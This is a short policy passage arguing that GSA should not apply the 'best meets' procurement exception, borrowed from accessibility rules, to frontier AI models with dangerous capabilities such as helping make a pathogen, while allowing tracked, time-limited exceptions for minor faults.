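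The "best meets" exception would be dangerous to copy for frontier AI. It makes sense for accessibility, because an agency needs some training system, and a colleague can read a page aloud to someone who can't use it. But if every lab's model could help a terrorist make a pathogen and none had adequate safeguards, buying the least dangerous one would not remove that risk. GSA should allow no exceptions for the most dangerous capabilities. It could allow them for ordinary faults, such as a slightly high error rate, if it recorded each exception centrally and set an end date for it.
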